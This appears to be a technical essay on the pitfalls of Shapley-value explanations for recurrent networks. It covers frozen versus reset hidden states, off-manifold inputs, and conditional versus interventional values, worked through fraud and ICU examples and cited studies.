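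In the fraud example, the flattened sequence has six inputs and 64 coalitions. Four of the inputs are already zero and receive no attribution, which leaves the settings change at the first step and the transfer at the third.

| Model | Base value | Settings change | Transfer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which players can be added, which need not match their order in time. In Model B, the settings change contributes nothing if it is added before the transfer and 0.6 if it is added after, for an average of 0.3. The transfer contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, for an average of 0.5.

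These figures also show what was wrong with the frozen-state explanations. The explanation for Model A was incomplete, but it attributed 0.2 to the transfer, the same as here. The explanation for Model B attributed 0.8 to the transfer, which falls to 0.5 once the settings change is credited with half of the effect that needed both.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe a similar effect in tabular data in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They start with two features and add an exact copy of the second. Under the conditional-expectation value function, the first feature's attribution is initially half its contribution alone plus half its contribution alongside the second feature. Adding the copy changes these weights to one third and two thirds, so the attribution generally changes even though the model's prediction is the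 same for every real input. The attributions therefore depend partly on which inputs count as players, and a row-by-row wrapper makes that choice by default.

Switching inputs at several steps at once also suits networks with a memory, because several events may have the same effect on the memory. If the customer had changed the settings at both the first and second steps, deleting either change alone would have left $m_3$ at 1. A method that removes one input at a time would therefore assign no importance to either change, whereas Shapley values give each change 0.3 in Model A.

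Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment with two noisy copies of one signal. Removing one input at a time credited the pair with only about half of its joint value when the copies were nearly identical, while their Shapley estimates credited it with roughly all.

So the fault lies in how people apply KernelSHAP to sequences, and the regression works as intended. TimeSHAP supports this diagnosis because it keeps KernelSHAP's loss function and weights but changes what the coalitions switch on and off. Someone who thinks KernelSHAP is unsuitable for sequences could still reply that flattening creates too many players and loses the order of events.

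### Too many players

A window of 24 hours with 14 weather measurements has 336 players and $2^{336}$ coalitions, a number with 102 digits. Zhao and colleagues avoided the full calculation by starting with every value at its baseline and restoring the real values one at a time, in random order. The change in the result at each step is one sample of the restored value's marginal contribution. They repeated the process in reverse order and averaged the two samples for each value.

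Each pass through the 336 inputs takes 337 runs of the model, however many coalitions exist. In a smaller synthetic test, with 24 steps and eight features, about 111,000 runs took half a second on one graphics processor. The number of coalitions is therefore not a decisive objection, at least for windows of this size.

Longer windows and tighter deadlines make SHAP harder to use. *ShaTS* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in networks of industrial devices, describes a test that ran ordinary SHAP on whole windows and combined the results afterwards. As the windows grew, the time needed for each one relatively quickly exceeded the assumed limit for real-time use, mainly because there were more Shapley values to compute. A bank that explains a handful of blocked transfers a day could accept such delays more easily than a factory that needs an answer within a second.

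Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that the number of inputs multiplies with the number of time steps, so a chart with a score for each input quickly overwhelms the reader. Showing only the largest few of the 336 values helps, but it can hide an influence that the network accumulates in small amounts over many steps.

Attributions are also hard to average over many sequences. SHAP's film-review demonstration omits the library's usual summary chart because it would combine words by their position in the text, and the tenth word of one review is unrelated to the tenth word of another. Averaging events across bank accounts would have the same problem unless the programmer first grouped them by type or by their distance from the prediction.

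### The loss of time order

Crabbé and van der Schaar also object that "the time ordering is forgotten" when every input at every step counts as a separate feature. They illustrate this with a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price has peaked. The model needs three consecutive prices to recognise a peak, so a single price means little without its neighbours. They call methods that treat the steps as separate features "static", and suggest that ignoring the order may explain why such methods had performed poorly on recurrent networks in earlier tests.

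This is partly right. The network still processes every coalition in the correct order, because each value that stays on remains at its original step, and the score reflects that order. The regression, however, does not use the order of the columns. Shuffling them and changing the wrapper to match would leave the exact attributions the same.

The attributions can still show when an input mattered. Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM on synthetic data in which one feature was informative only at steps 8 to 11 of the window and another only at steps 16 to 19. They estimated the midpoints of these ranges as 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true values of 9.5 and 17.5. The LSTM was the only part of the procedure that handled the steps in sequence.

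The attributions cannot show whether the order mattered. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) argue in *OrdShap* that existing methods keep the order fixed and so mix the effect of a value with the effect of its position. In their toy example, someone draws items from a pile. A hat is worth 3 points only if a bag has come first, and gloves score only as a left and right pair. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth nothing, as is any selection from it in the same order, so every Shapley value is zero. If the bag had come first, the three hats would have been worth 9 points.

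The same thing happens in Model B if the large transfer comes first and the settings change comes last. The final score is 0.1, which is also the base value, and every attribution is zero. In the reverse order, the score is 0.9. The zeros are correct because the attributions divide the difference between the score and the base value, and here that difference is zero. An analyst who wants to know whether the order kept this account's score low needs a method that also rearranges the events, as OrdShap does.

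The point about time order is a weak defence of the original complaint. An explanation restricted to the latest event does not show the effect of order either, and TimeSHAP also keeps the events in their original order. Failing to show this effect is a general limitation of ordinary Shapley values for sequences, and it is no reason to prefer a method that leaves out the earlier events.

### Which Shapley properties survive

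Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a property can hold for the value function $v$ without holding for the model $f$. Both $v_{\text{reset}}$ and $v_{\text{frozen}}$ are legitimate games, so every Shapley property holds within each of them. Users may feel safe with a row-by-row explanation because of these guarantees, but for them it matters more which properties also hold for the deployed model's score on the full sequence.

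**Local accuracy** holds under a freeze but not under a reset, as the totals of 0.9 and 0.3 showed. It holds under a freeze only because the base value already includes the history. If the base value is instead the score of a sequence of zeros, the difference to explain is 0.8 in both models, but Model A's frozen attributions add up to only 0.2.

**The dummy property**, that an input the model never uses gets zero, also survives for the latest event's features, whichever state the wrapper supplies. But users often want to reason in the opposite direction, from a zero attribution to an irrelevant input, and a reset makes this especially unsafe. Consider a third model:

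$$\text{Model C: } y_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,m_t a_t.$$

Model C also scores the original sequence at 0.9. It responds to large transfers only after a settings change, so the large transfer has no effect when the state is reset. The transfer therefore gets an attribution of zero, although the real score would have been 0.1 without it.

The settings change gets no attribution, which is different from the attribution of zero that the missingness property requires for an absent feature. The change was in the account's history but outside the game, so its absence from the chart is not evidence that it had no effect.

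**Symmetry** holds among the features of the latest event but not between features of events at different times. In Model C, the settings change and the transfer contribute nothing separately and 0.8 together, so they are interchangeable. KernelSHAP on the flattened sequence gives them 0.4 each. The frozen-state explanation gives the transfer the whole 0.8 only because it came last.

The frozen-state attributions come closer to satisfying **consistency**. Suppose a developer changes the model so that a feature of the latest event adds at least as much as before to every coalition drawn from the whole sequence. The coalitions in the frozen-state game are exactly those that include the entire history, so the feature's frozen attribution cannot fall.

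The same reasoning applies to a reset only if a history of baseline events leaves the network in its starting state, $h_0$. That is true in this example because zeros leave the memory at 0. In a trained network, a run of average events will usually move the state away from $h_0$. A change that makes a feature more influential on every real or partly masked sequence could then still lower that feature's reset-state attribution.

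### What readers take the attributions to mean

The claim that readers treat attributions as a full account of what a prediction was based on is empirical, and the best evidence on it is indirect. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with one of two explanation tools and then surveyed 197 more. Five of the 11 used SHAP, and the others used a tool for a type of model simple enough to inspect directly.

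Kaur and colleagues planted faults in a census dataset to see whether participants would notice them. For example, two columns recorded the same information about education. Such duplication can divide the credit between the columns and make each look less important than education is. Only three of the 11 participants identified the problem. Although everyone had a tutorial, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations, though this tendency was weaker among the more experienced participants.

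People who miss credit shared between two visible columns would probably also miss credit absorbed into a base value. But the participants worked with ordinary tables, not recurrent models, so the study supports the general worry about overtrust without measuring how often people misread frozen-state explanations. A fraud analyst who can already see the account history may also be harder to mislead than a data scientist who sees only a chart.

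It also matters what researchers disclose about their explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions. For a recurrent network, those assumptions include the hidden state that the wrapper supplies.

A chart for Model B could include the note "earlier events held fixed; score without this transfer: 0.1". The attribution of 0.8 would then be correct as a narrower measure of how much the transfer raised the score, given the account's earlier events. A reset-state explanation is harder to fix with a note, because an accurate note would have to identify the explained score as 0.3 for an account with no history, while the analyst is looking at a score of 0.9.

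## When explaining only the newest input is a legitimate question

With the hidden state frozen, KernelSHAP correctly measures what the newest input added, given everything before it. An analyst who has already reviewed an account's history may want to know exactly that. But the same attributions can be wrong as an explanation of what the whole prediction is based on, because that explanation has to include the history.

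### What the reader already knows

Hospital alerts are a good example of when to ask the narrower question. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) studies how to explain an alert telling a doctor that a patient's predicted risk of dying has risen. It argues that the explanation should focus on what is new since the doctor last saw the patient. A heart rate that has been high for days may account for much of the risk, but it does not explain why the risk went up this afternoon.

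The meaning of a score can also depend on the one before it. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50% risk of sepsis, which is good news if the risk was 90% earlier and alarming if it was 10%.

People need an explanation that covers the whole history when they don't know that history or have to justify the score as a whole. A doctor who takes over in the evening has not seen the morning's results. A customer whose account the bank has blocked wants to know why, and the last transfer may be only part of the reason. A developer checking whether a model relies on something improper also needs the whole history, because an explanation that freezes the hidden state leaves out every earlier input.

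Even the doctor may need an explanation of more than the newest input. The network that Hardt and colleagues explained reads one laboratory result per step, and they chose alerts with at least 40 new events since the doctor's last round. Their best method compares the real sequence with an altered one. The altered sequence is the same up to that round, but each later result repeats the last value known at the time of the round. This also holds the past fixed, but the fixed part ends at the doctor's last round instead of at the previous step. KernelSHAP could do the same if a wrapper stored the hidden state from that round and let the explainer switch off everything since.

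An intensive-care doctor and two medical students rated the results that each method selected for 40 alerts. On average, they accepted 57% of this method's selections as signs that the patient had deteriorated, compared with 24% of random selections. Simple statistics on abnormal values reached 52%, so the neural method's advantage over them is uncertain. The raters judged the patient's condition, which does not directly test what moved the network's prediction.

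### Hourly explanations in intensive care

Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, applied KernelSHAP with a frozen state to a network with three LSTM layers. Every hour, the network predicts the risk that a child will die in the paediatric intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Its inputs are 398 features for each hour, including vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and treatments, but no diagnoses. The data covered 9,855 stays, about 4% of which ended in death, and the researchers explained the network's predictions for a test set of 2,008 of these stays. Twelve hours after admission, the network's AUC on the test set was 0.93, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 for two standard clinical scores.

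Before training the network, Ho and colleagues recoded the inputs as changes. The entries for the first hour describe the child relative to an average patient, and each later entry is the difference from the hour before. If an hour had no new measurement, they carried the last value forward, so the difference is zero.

This makes zero a meaningful baseline. Suppose a child's heart rate has been 160 beats per minute all night and the unit's average is 100. If the inputs were levels, with zero standing for the average, setting the heart rate input to zero would represent a dramatic recovery to 100 within an hour. In the recoded data, setting it to zero means that the rate is still 160. Most recoded entries are zero, so the network was trained on many such hours.

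The drawback of the recoding is that a repeat measurement with the same result looks identical to no measurement. A doctor might consider a stable reading after a new treatment important, but the network's input doesn't show that anyone took a reading.

It also makes the hidden state necessary. The network can calculate the current heart rate only by adding up the changes, and only the hidden state can store the total. If the wrapper reset the state, the network would process the hour as the first of a stay, so a fall of 10 beats would count as a heart rate 10 beats below average, even in a child whose heart was racing.

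Ho and colleagues avoided this by changing the KernelSHAP code to carry the hidden state forward from earlier steps. The changes are Ferreira's, since the 2021 revision of their paper refers readers to *Interpreting recurrent neural networks on multivariate time series* for them.

They solve the regression separately for each hour. The base value is what the network would have predicted if nothing new had been recorded in that hour. In their illustration, the base value is 0.15 and the prediction is 0.45. The difference of 0.30 is the sum of 0.25 for a fall in heart rate, −0.15 for a rise in blood pressure, and 0.20 for an unchanged dose of epinephrine.

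The 0.20 cannot be a correct Shapley value under this baseline, because an unchanged dose and its stand-in are both zero, so switching the dose off does not alter the input. The example is hypothetical, but Ho and colleagues report that drugs and treatments with long unchanged periods were significant contributors in their KernelSHAP results. Some of that credit could legitimately come from the hours in which a dose changed. Some could be sampling error, which would not cancel out over many hours because they averaged the absolute values of the attributions.

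### What an average over many hours can show

For two children who died, Ho and colleagues averaged the attributions over 15 hours in which the predicted risk rose. One was an infant with pneumonia caused by whooping cough, and the highest-ranked features mostly concerned breathing or infection. The other was a three-year-old with seizures caused by bleeding inside the skull, and intracranial pressure ranked third.

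The rankings are plausible, especially since the network had no access to the diagnoses. But doctors choose what to measure partly based on what they suspect, so a ranking can match a diagnosis just because the relevant measurements exist. Ho and colleagues raise a similar concern about antibiotics, which were a distinctive feature of sepsis patients, who receive them more often.

Because the averages use absolute values, they show how strongly a feature moved the predictions but not in which direction. If blood pressure adds 0.1 to the risk in one hour and subtracts 0.1 in the next, its average is 0.1 even though the two effects cancel. Ho and colleagues describe the top features as "responsible for this ROM increase" (ROM is the risk of mortality), but a treatment that lowered the risk every hour could also have ranked highest.

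Even with the signs kept, the average would not explain the whole prediction, because the base value for each hour already includes the effects of all earlier hours. Suppose something recorded in the first hour raises the risk by 0.3 for the rest of a 100-hour stay. It gets an attribution of 0.3 in the first hour, but after that its effect is part of the base value, so its average over the stay is 0.003. A vital sign that moves the prediction up or down by 0.01 every hour would rank above it.

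Age is an extreme case. It enters the data in the first hour and then barely changes, because it is measured in years and grows by only one hour at a time. Exact hourly attributions would therefore credit age almost entirely in the first hour, however much the network relied on it later.

Drugs and treatments ranked high for individual children during unstable periods but much lower when averaged over the whole test set. Ho and colleagues suggest that long stable periods diluted their contribution. Vital signs made up 30 of the 50 highest-ranked features overall. This ranking is useful for seeing which measurements moved the hourly predictions most. But Ho and colleagues also suggest treating the averages as the network's "weights", like those of a logistic regression. The hourly attributions cannot support that, because a feature can keep the predicted risk high for a week while hardly changing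 it from one hour to the next.

They also tried their own method, Learned Binary Masks, which can cover earlier hours. It searches the whole stay for a small set of entries that, when set to zero, bring the predictions close to zero. Of its 50 highest-ranked features, 39 were also in KernelSHAP's top 50. But both lists combine all hours, so the overlap does not show that KernelSHAP credited the right hour.

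### FIT and the shift in the prediction

Other researchers have designed methods specifically to explain what new observations add. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed Feature Importance in Time, or FIT. It scores a set $S$ of new observations at step $t$ by how much of the latest shift in the prediction they explain:

$$I(x_S, t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

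Here $p(y \mid X_{0:t})$ is the model's predicted probability of each outcome, given all inputs up to step $t$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term is the total shift in the prediction since the previous step. The second is the part of that shift left unexplained when the model receives only the new observations in $S$. FIT fills in the other new observations with samples from a second model, which generates plausible values given the past and the observations in $S$, then averages the resulting predictions.

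For example, a patient's risk might rise from 10% to 50%. The total shift is then 0.51, using natural logarithms.

| New observation shown alone | Predicted risk | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 40% | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Temperature | 10% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Oxygen level | 5% | 0.83 | −0.32 |

A negative score means the observation alone moves the prediction further from its final value, not that it lowers the risk. If the risk had fallen from 50% to 10% and blood pressure explained most of the fall, its score would still be positive. The scores do not add up to the total shift. Two observations that matter only in combination can each score zero unless the user scores them as a pair.

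All of FIT's terms include the real history, so FIT, like a frozen-state explanation, assigns no importance to earlier inputs. Tonekaboni and colleagues left delayed effects to future work.

A simulation by Tonekaboni and colleagues shows how much an evaluation depends on the question. The data come from a process that switches between two states. In the first state the outcome depends only on feature 1, and in the second only on feature 2. They counted the relevant feature as important only at the moment of a switch. By this standard, FIT identified the important inputs with an AUC of 0.80, and none of the other methods exceeded 0.57.

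The gradient-based methods often found the right feature but kept crediting it at every step while the state lasted. The test counted this as an error, even though the feature determined the outcome at all of those steps. The methods explained changes badly, but their attributions were reasonable explanations of the individual predictions.

FIT's results on hospital data were mixed. Tonekaboni and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and deleted the 50 observations that each method ranked highest for each patient. Deleting FIT's choices lowered the AUC of a mortality model by 0.133, compared with 0.095 for the next best method. For a model that predicted treatments such as ventilation, five of the six other methods did better than FIT. Both tests used only patients whose condition changed substantially, which should favour a method designed to explain change, such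 as FIT.

### DeltaSHAP and signed contributions

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, returned to Shapley values to get attributions that show direction and add up to a meaningful total. The players are the measurements at the newest step $T$, and the value function is

$$v(S) = f\big(X_{T-W+1:T-1},\, x_T^S\big) - f\big(X_{T-W+1:T-1},\, x_T^{\varnothing}\big),$$

where $W$ is the length of the window the model reads, and $x_T^S$ contains only the new measurements in $S$. An absent measurement takes its most recent earlier value, a practice called forward-filling. The attributions add up to the prediction with all the new measurements minus the prediction without any of them.

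For an LSTM, this is a frozen-state explanation with a forward-filled baseline. The earlier inputs are the same in every coalition, so the hidden state before the newest step is also the same. Subtracting a constant from every coalition's value does not affect the Shapley values. DeltaSHAP averages the marginal contributions over 25 random orderings of the measurements actually taken, whereas KernelSHAP fits a regression.

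Kim and colleagues tested it with LSTMs on two tasks. The first used about 41,000 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would deteriorate severely within 24 hours. The second used about 40,000 admissions from the public PhysioNet 2019 competition to predict sepsis within 12 hours. They removed the highest-ranked new measurements one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed, giving more weight to the first removals.

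On the MIMIC-III task, DeltaSHAP scored 22.59 on this measure and the next best method scored 13.95, a 62% improvement. On the sepsis task, the scores were 3.68 and 3.27. DeltaSHAP also did best on most of the other measures. In one exception, for example, removing FIT's choices reduced the deterioration model's AUC slightly more than removing DeltaSHAP's did.

The size of the MIMIC-III result depends heavily on the baseline. The test replaces each removed measurement with its previous value, a method called forward-filling, as DeltaSHAP does when it calculates its attributions. When Kim and colleagues used zeros as DeltaSHAP's baseline instead, its score fell from 22.58 to 8.49, below several of its competitors. Forward-filling is a sensible choice because the data preparation already handled missing values that way. But the comparison does not show that Shapley values themselves caused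 the improvement.

The speed advantage is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues report 0.02 seconds per batch for DeltaSHAP and 0.03 for the fastest alternatives, but they report 0.05 seconds for what appears to be the same configuration in their test of DeltaSHAP's components.

### When older inputs explain the latest change

The effect of the newest input can differ from the change since the last prediction. In the fraud example, suppose two large transfers follow the settings change. Model B scores both at 0.9, so the second transfer does not change the score. A frozen-state explanation with a baseline of zeros still attributes 0.8 to the second transfer, because the score would have been 0.1 if an empty event had come instead. A forward-filled baseline replaces the second transfer with another large transfer, so the attribution is zero.

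Forward-filling does not always remove the discrepancy, because an LSTM updates its hidden state at every step, even when the input contains nothing new, so its prediction can drift. Kim and colleagues describe DeltaSHAP as explaining the difference between consecutive predictions, but it starts from a prediction for the current step without the new measurements, which can differ from the previous step's prediction. The base values in Ho and colleagues' hourly explanations can differ from the previous hour's predictions for the same reason.

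A later paper from the DeltaSHAP group, *Delta-XAI*, splits the actual change between two predictions into three parts. The result holds for Shapley values calculated over the whole window with a fixed baseline:

- the attributions of inputs that have arrived since the first prediction;
- the change in the attributions of inputs that were present both times;
- minus the earlier attributions of inputs that have since dropped out of the window.

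In the original fraud sequence, Model B's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the transfer arrives. The whole-sequence attribution of the settings change rises from 0 to 0.3, and the transfer gets 0.5. So 0.3 of the rise is a delayed effect of the settings change two steps earlier. The frozen-state explanation attributes the full 0.8 rise to the transfer. An analyst who asks why the score jumped would probably want to know about the settings change too.

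The third part matters for models with a fixed window. If a model reads only the last 30 events, the score can fall simply because a suspicious login has dropped out of the window. DeltaSHAP cannot show this because it compares two predictions that use the same window. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also miss delayed effects.

*Delta-XAI* introduces another method, SWING, which can credit older inputs. It adds up the model's gradients along a path through earlier windows. In the paper's tests, which did not include DeltaSHAP, SWING did best on most measures, while an adapted version of FIT did poorly at identifying the observations that moved the prediction most. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, later tested their own implementation of SWING on 50 temperature predictions from simulated data-centre readings and did not find it better than the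 alternatives.

### What the label has to say

Rajkumar and colleagues' system is also a useful example of labelling. To save computation, it calculates a new explanation only when the score or the inputs have changed enough or the last explanation is too old. Otherwise, it shows the previous explanation with the label "cached event context" so that engineers do not mistake it for an explanation of the current change.

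A frozen-state explanation needs a similar label, which should give the score without the new input and the point where the fixed part of the history ends, such as the previous event or a doctor's last visit. With that label, the attributions are a correct account of what the new input added. They would be wrong under the heading "reasons for this score", because they give no credit to earlier events.

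## Inputs and hidden states that never occur together

A frozen-state explanation uses a real hidden state, which summarises past inputs that often predict the current one. If the explainer replaces the current input but keeps the state, it can create a pair that never occurred in training. The explanation can therefore depend on data the model never relies on, including cases that may be impossible.

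### A heart rate that falls from 150 to 80

Suppose a monitor records a patient's heart rate every minute, and the rate has been 150 for an hour. With the training average as its baseline, KernelSHAP removes the latest reading by replacing it with 80. A heart rate rarely falls that far in a minute, so the network had almost no chance to learn how to score such a drop. It might treat the drop as a recovery, an emergency or a loose sensor.

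Three simple formulas show how much this can matter. Each calculates a risk from the current reading $x_t$, the previous reading $x_{t-1}$ stored in the hidden state, or both.

| Formula | Real score | Score with 80 | Attribution to the latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.004\,x_t$ | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| $0.004\,x_{t-1}$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $0.004\,x_t + 0.005\,\lvert x_t - x_{t-1}\rvert$ | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.07 |

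If heart rates hardly change from one minute to the next, the three formulas give almost the same score for every real patient. But the latest reading appears to raise the risk under the first formula, have no effect under the second and lower the risk under the third. The attributions differ only because the formulas score a drop in heart rate differently, and no patient had such a drop.

### Either error can occur without the other

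In the fraud example, the frozen-state explanations omit the past, but they don't create an impossible pair of input and hidden state. Switching off the large transfer leaves an event of zeros after a settings change, which matches the account's second event, an ordinary login.

An explainer can also avoid impossible pairs deliberately, by drawing replacements that plausibly follow the history:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(G(h_{t-1}, X_t)) \,\big|\, X_t^S = x_t^S,\; h_{t-1}\big].$$

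Here $X_t$ is a random event that agrees with the real one on the features in $S$ and fits the real hidden state. For the patient above, the replacement readings might average 148. Under the first formula, the latest reading then gets an attribution of 0.008 instead of 0.28, because the past had already made it predictable. The base value rises to 0.592, and the hour at 150 still gets no attribution.

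Resetting the hidden state to $h_0$ removes all information about past events, but it doesn't always create an impossible pair. Every training sequence starts from $h_0$, so the network has often processed ordinary first events from that state. The pair is impossible when the event never comes first in a sequence, as with a transfer out of an account that has not yet received any money.

Explainers that perturb the whole sequence can give past inputs their share of the attribution, but they often create sequences that could not occur. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling calendar features independently can put Friday noon directly after Monday midnight. In the glucose example, switching off one reading in the middle of the hour at 150 replaces it with 80, so the new hidden state summarises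 a history that no patient had. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) criticises TimeSHAP and several related methods for filling absent stretches with fixed, unrealistic values, and generates replacements instead.

### What goes wrong with spliced data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. The data manifold is the part of the input space where real data lie, and an input outside it is off-manifold. KernelSHAP fills in absent features with values from other data points, and many of the resulting spliced inputs are off-manifold unless the features are independent.

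Their theoretical argument concerns models that make the same predictions on real data. If a few underlying quantities determine many features, apart from noise, the features must satisfy constraints. A developer can add a term to the model that is zero whenever the constraints hold, and predictions on real data will not change. But splices break the constraints, so the added term can change the attributions. The third heart-rate formula includes such a term, based on the constraint $x_t = x_{t-1}$.

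Frye and colleagues then tested explanations of an outlier detector on 10,000 synthetic data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same underlying value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. The detector classified every point correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest attributions.

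With spliced data, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Explanations failed far less often when absent features were drawn from their distribution given the present ones. The splicing itself had created outliers. If the present features come from a point with an underlying value of 0 and the absent ones from a point with a value of 1, the mixture looks abnormal even without the five odd features. Following a hidden state from an hour at 150 with a reading of 80 creates the same kind of artificial anomaly.

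In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the person's sex changed. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its average attribution to sex was zero with spliced data, but similar to the original's when the replacements preserved the correlations.

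The zero is accurate only in that changing the entry for sex alone has almost no effect on the new model. Other features, such as marital status and relationship, carry much of the same information, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the predictions no longer varied with sex.

### Staying close to the data

Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate the model's average output given only the present features. The first trains a generative model to complete a partial input with plausible values. The explainer then runs the model being explained on several completions and averages its outputs. The same generative model can be used to explain any number of models trained on the same data.

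The second trains a surrogate, a separate network $g$ that receives only the present features and tries to reproduce the explained model's output for the full input. Training minimises the average of

$$\big(f(x) - g(x_S)\big)^2.$$

The prediction that minimizes squared error is the conditional average, so $g(x_S)$ estimates $v(S)$ directly. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative method, but each new model requires a new surrogate. To explain only the latest event of a sequence, one could give the surrogate the real hidden state and the partial event.

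Frye and colleagues compared the squared errors on test data:

| Data | Splicing | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The surrogate had the lowest error throughout, and on the drug data it came very close to the minimum possible. Conditional averages minimise this error by definition, so the comparison shows which method estimates them better, but not whether they are the right thing to estimate.

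Hertel and colleagues avoid replacements by training the forecasting model itself on inputs with parts missing, so that it learns to handle absent features. Their model, a Transformer, had about 1% more error than an ordinary Transformer on two datasets and about 8% less on a third, but training took 2 to 13 times as long. They suggest that other types of model could use similar training. To get explanations this way, a bank would have to replace its existing network with one trained on incomplete inputs.

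### Interventional and conditional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reject the aim of these repairs. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, they argue that the conditional expectation is the wrong target, and that the independence approximation KernelSHAP uses to estimate it already gives the right quantity.

They treat the model as a mechanism whose inputs cause its output. To measure an input's effect, one should set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone, which they call an intervention. In the real world, changing one quantity may change others, but typing a new number into one input of a program does not alter the rest. The absent features therefore keep their usual joint distribution, whatever values the present ones take:

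$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The symbol $do$ marks an intervention, and $X_{\bar S}$ denotes the absent features. Shapley values that use this rule are called interventional or marginal. Conditional Shapley values are instead computed by treating the present features as evidence about the absent ones.

Interventional values show which features affect the model's output, but they may depend on impossible inputs. Conditional values can credit a feature the model does not use, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem for a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which correlates with these features, received a conditional attribution although it was not an input.

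Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of Shapley value on linear models, including some trained on smartphone motion data. They defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the distance of its value from the average, and interventional values came closer to this. That result was almost inevitable, because this formula gives the exact interventional value for a linear model. Linear models also behave predictably on impossible inputs, so the test could not detect the failures that Frye and colleagues found.

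Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Their first case is a loan applicant who wants to know how to lower a model's risk score. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This again followed largely from the test's setup, since the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds. But the test does match what the applicant needs to know.

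The second case is a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. The simulation used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a type that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and found more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. However, a model that used correlated genes together did about as well with interventional values, and it took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

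The choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values is still unsettled, according to Gnasso (2026) in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. Gnasso prefers conditional values for some purposes and notes that recent releases of widely used software default to interventional ones. Readers' preferences are a poor guide to this choice, because analysts in the study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found explanations clearest when the explainer drew every absent feature independently, which is the method most likely to produce impossible inputs.

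Interventional values suit the question of what a recurrent network relied on, because that question is about the model. But those values depend on how the network handles impossible pairs, which may be a poor guide to how it handles real patients. A developer can check for this problem by repeating the explanation with several replacement values, such as 80, 120 and 148. If a reading's attribution changes sign, or stops shrinking as the replacement approaches the real value, the explanation probably reflects the network's behaviour in cases it never learned to handle. A developer worried about loose sensors may want to study that behaviour.

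### The hidden state as a feature

Earlier events determine the hidden state exactly, so adding the hidden state as another player to credit the past causes a problem. Suppose half of all accounts have had a settings change, the network's memory $m$ is 1 for those accounts and 0 for the rest, and the score is $0.1 + 0.6m$. An account with a settings change scores 0.7, which is 0.3 above the average.

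| What counts as the model | Type of value | Settings change | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final step only | Interventional | 0 | 0.3 |
| Final step only | Conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Whole network | Either | 0.3 | not a player |

The first two rows have the same structure as an example by Janzing and colleagues, in which a model uses one feature and ignores an exact copy of it. The final step uses only the memory, so the interventional explanation assigns the settings change zero attribution. It also evaluates cases where the settings changed but the memory has no record of the change, a combination the network could never produce. The conditional explanation avoids those cases but splits a single influence between the settings change and its record in memory.

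The third row avoids both problems by treating the whole network as the model. The settings change is then an input, and the memory is an internal result that the network recomputes, so an interventional explainer can attribute the full effect to the past. The zero in the first row came from treating only the final step as the model, as a frozen-state wrapper also does.

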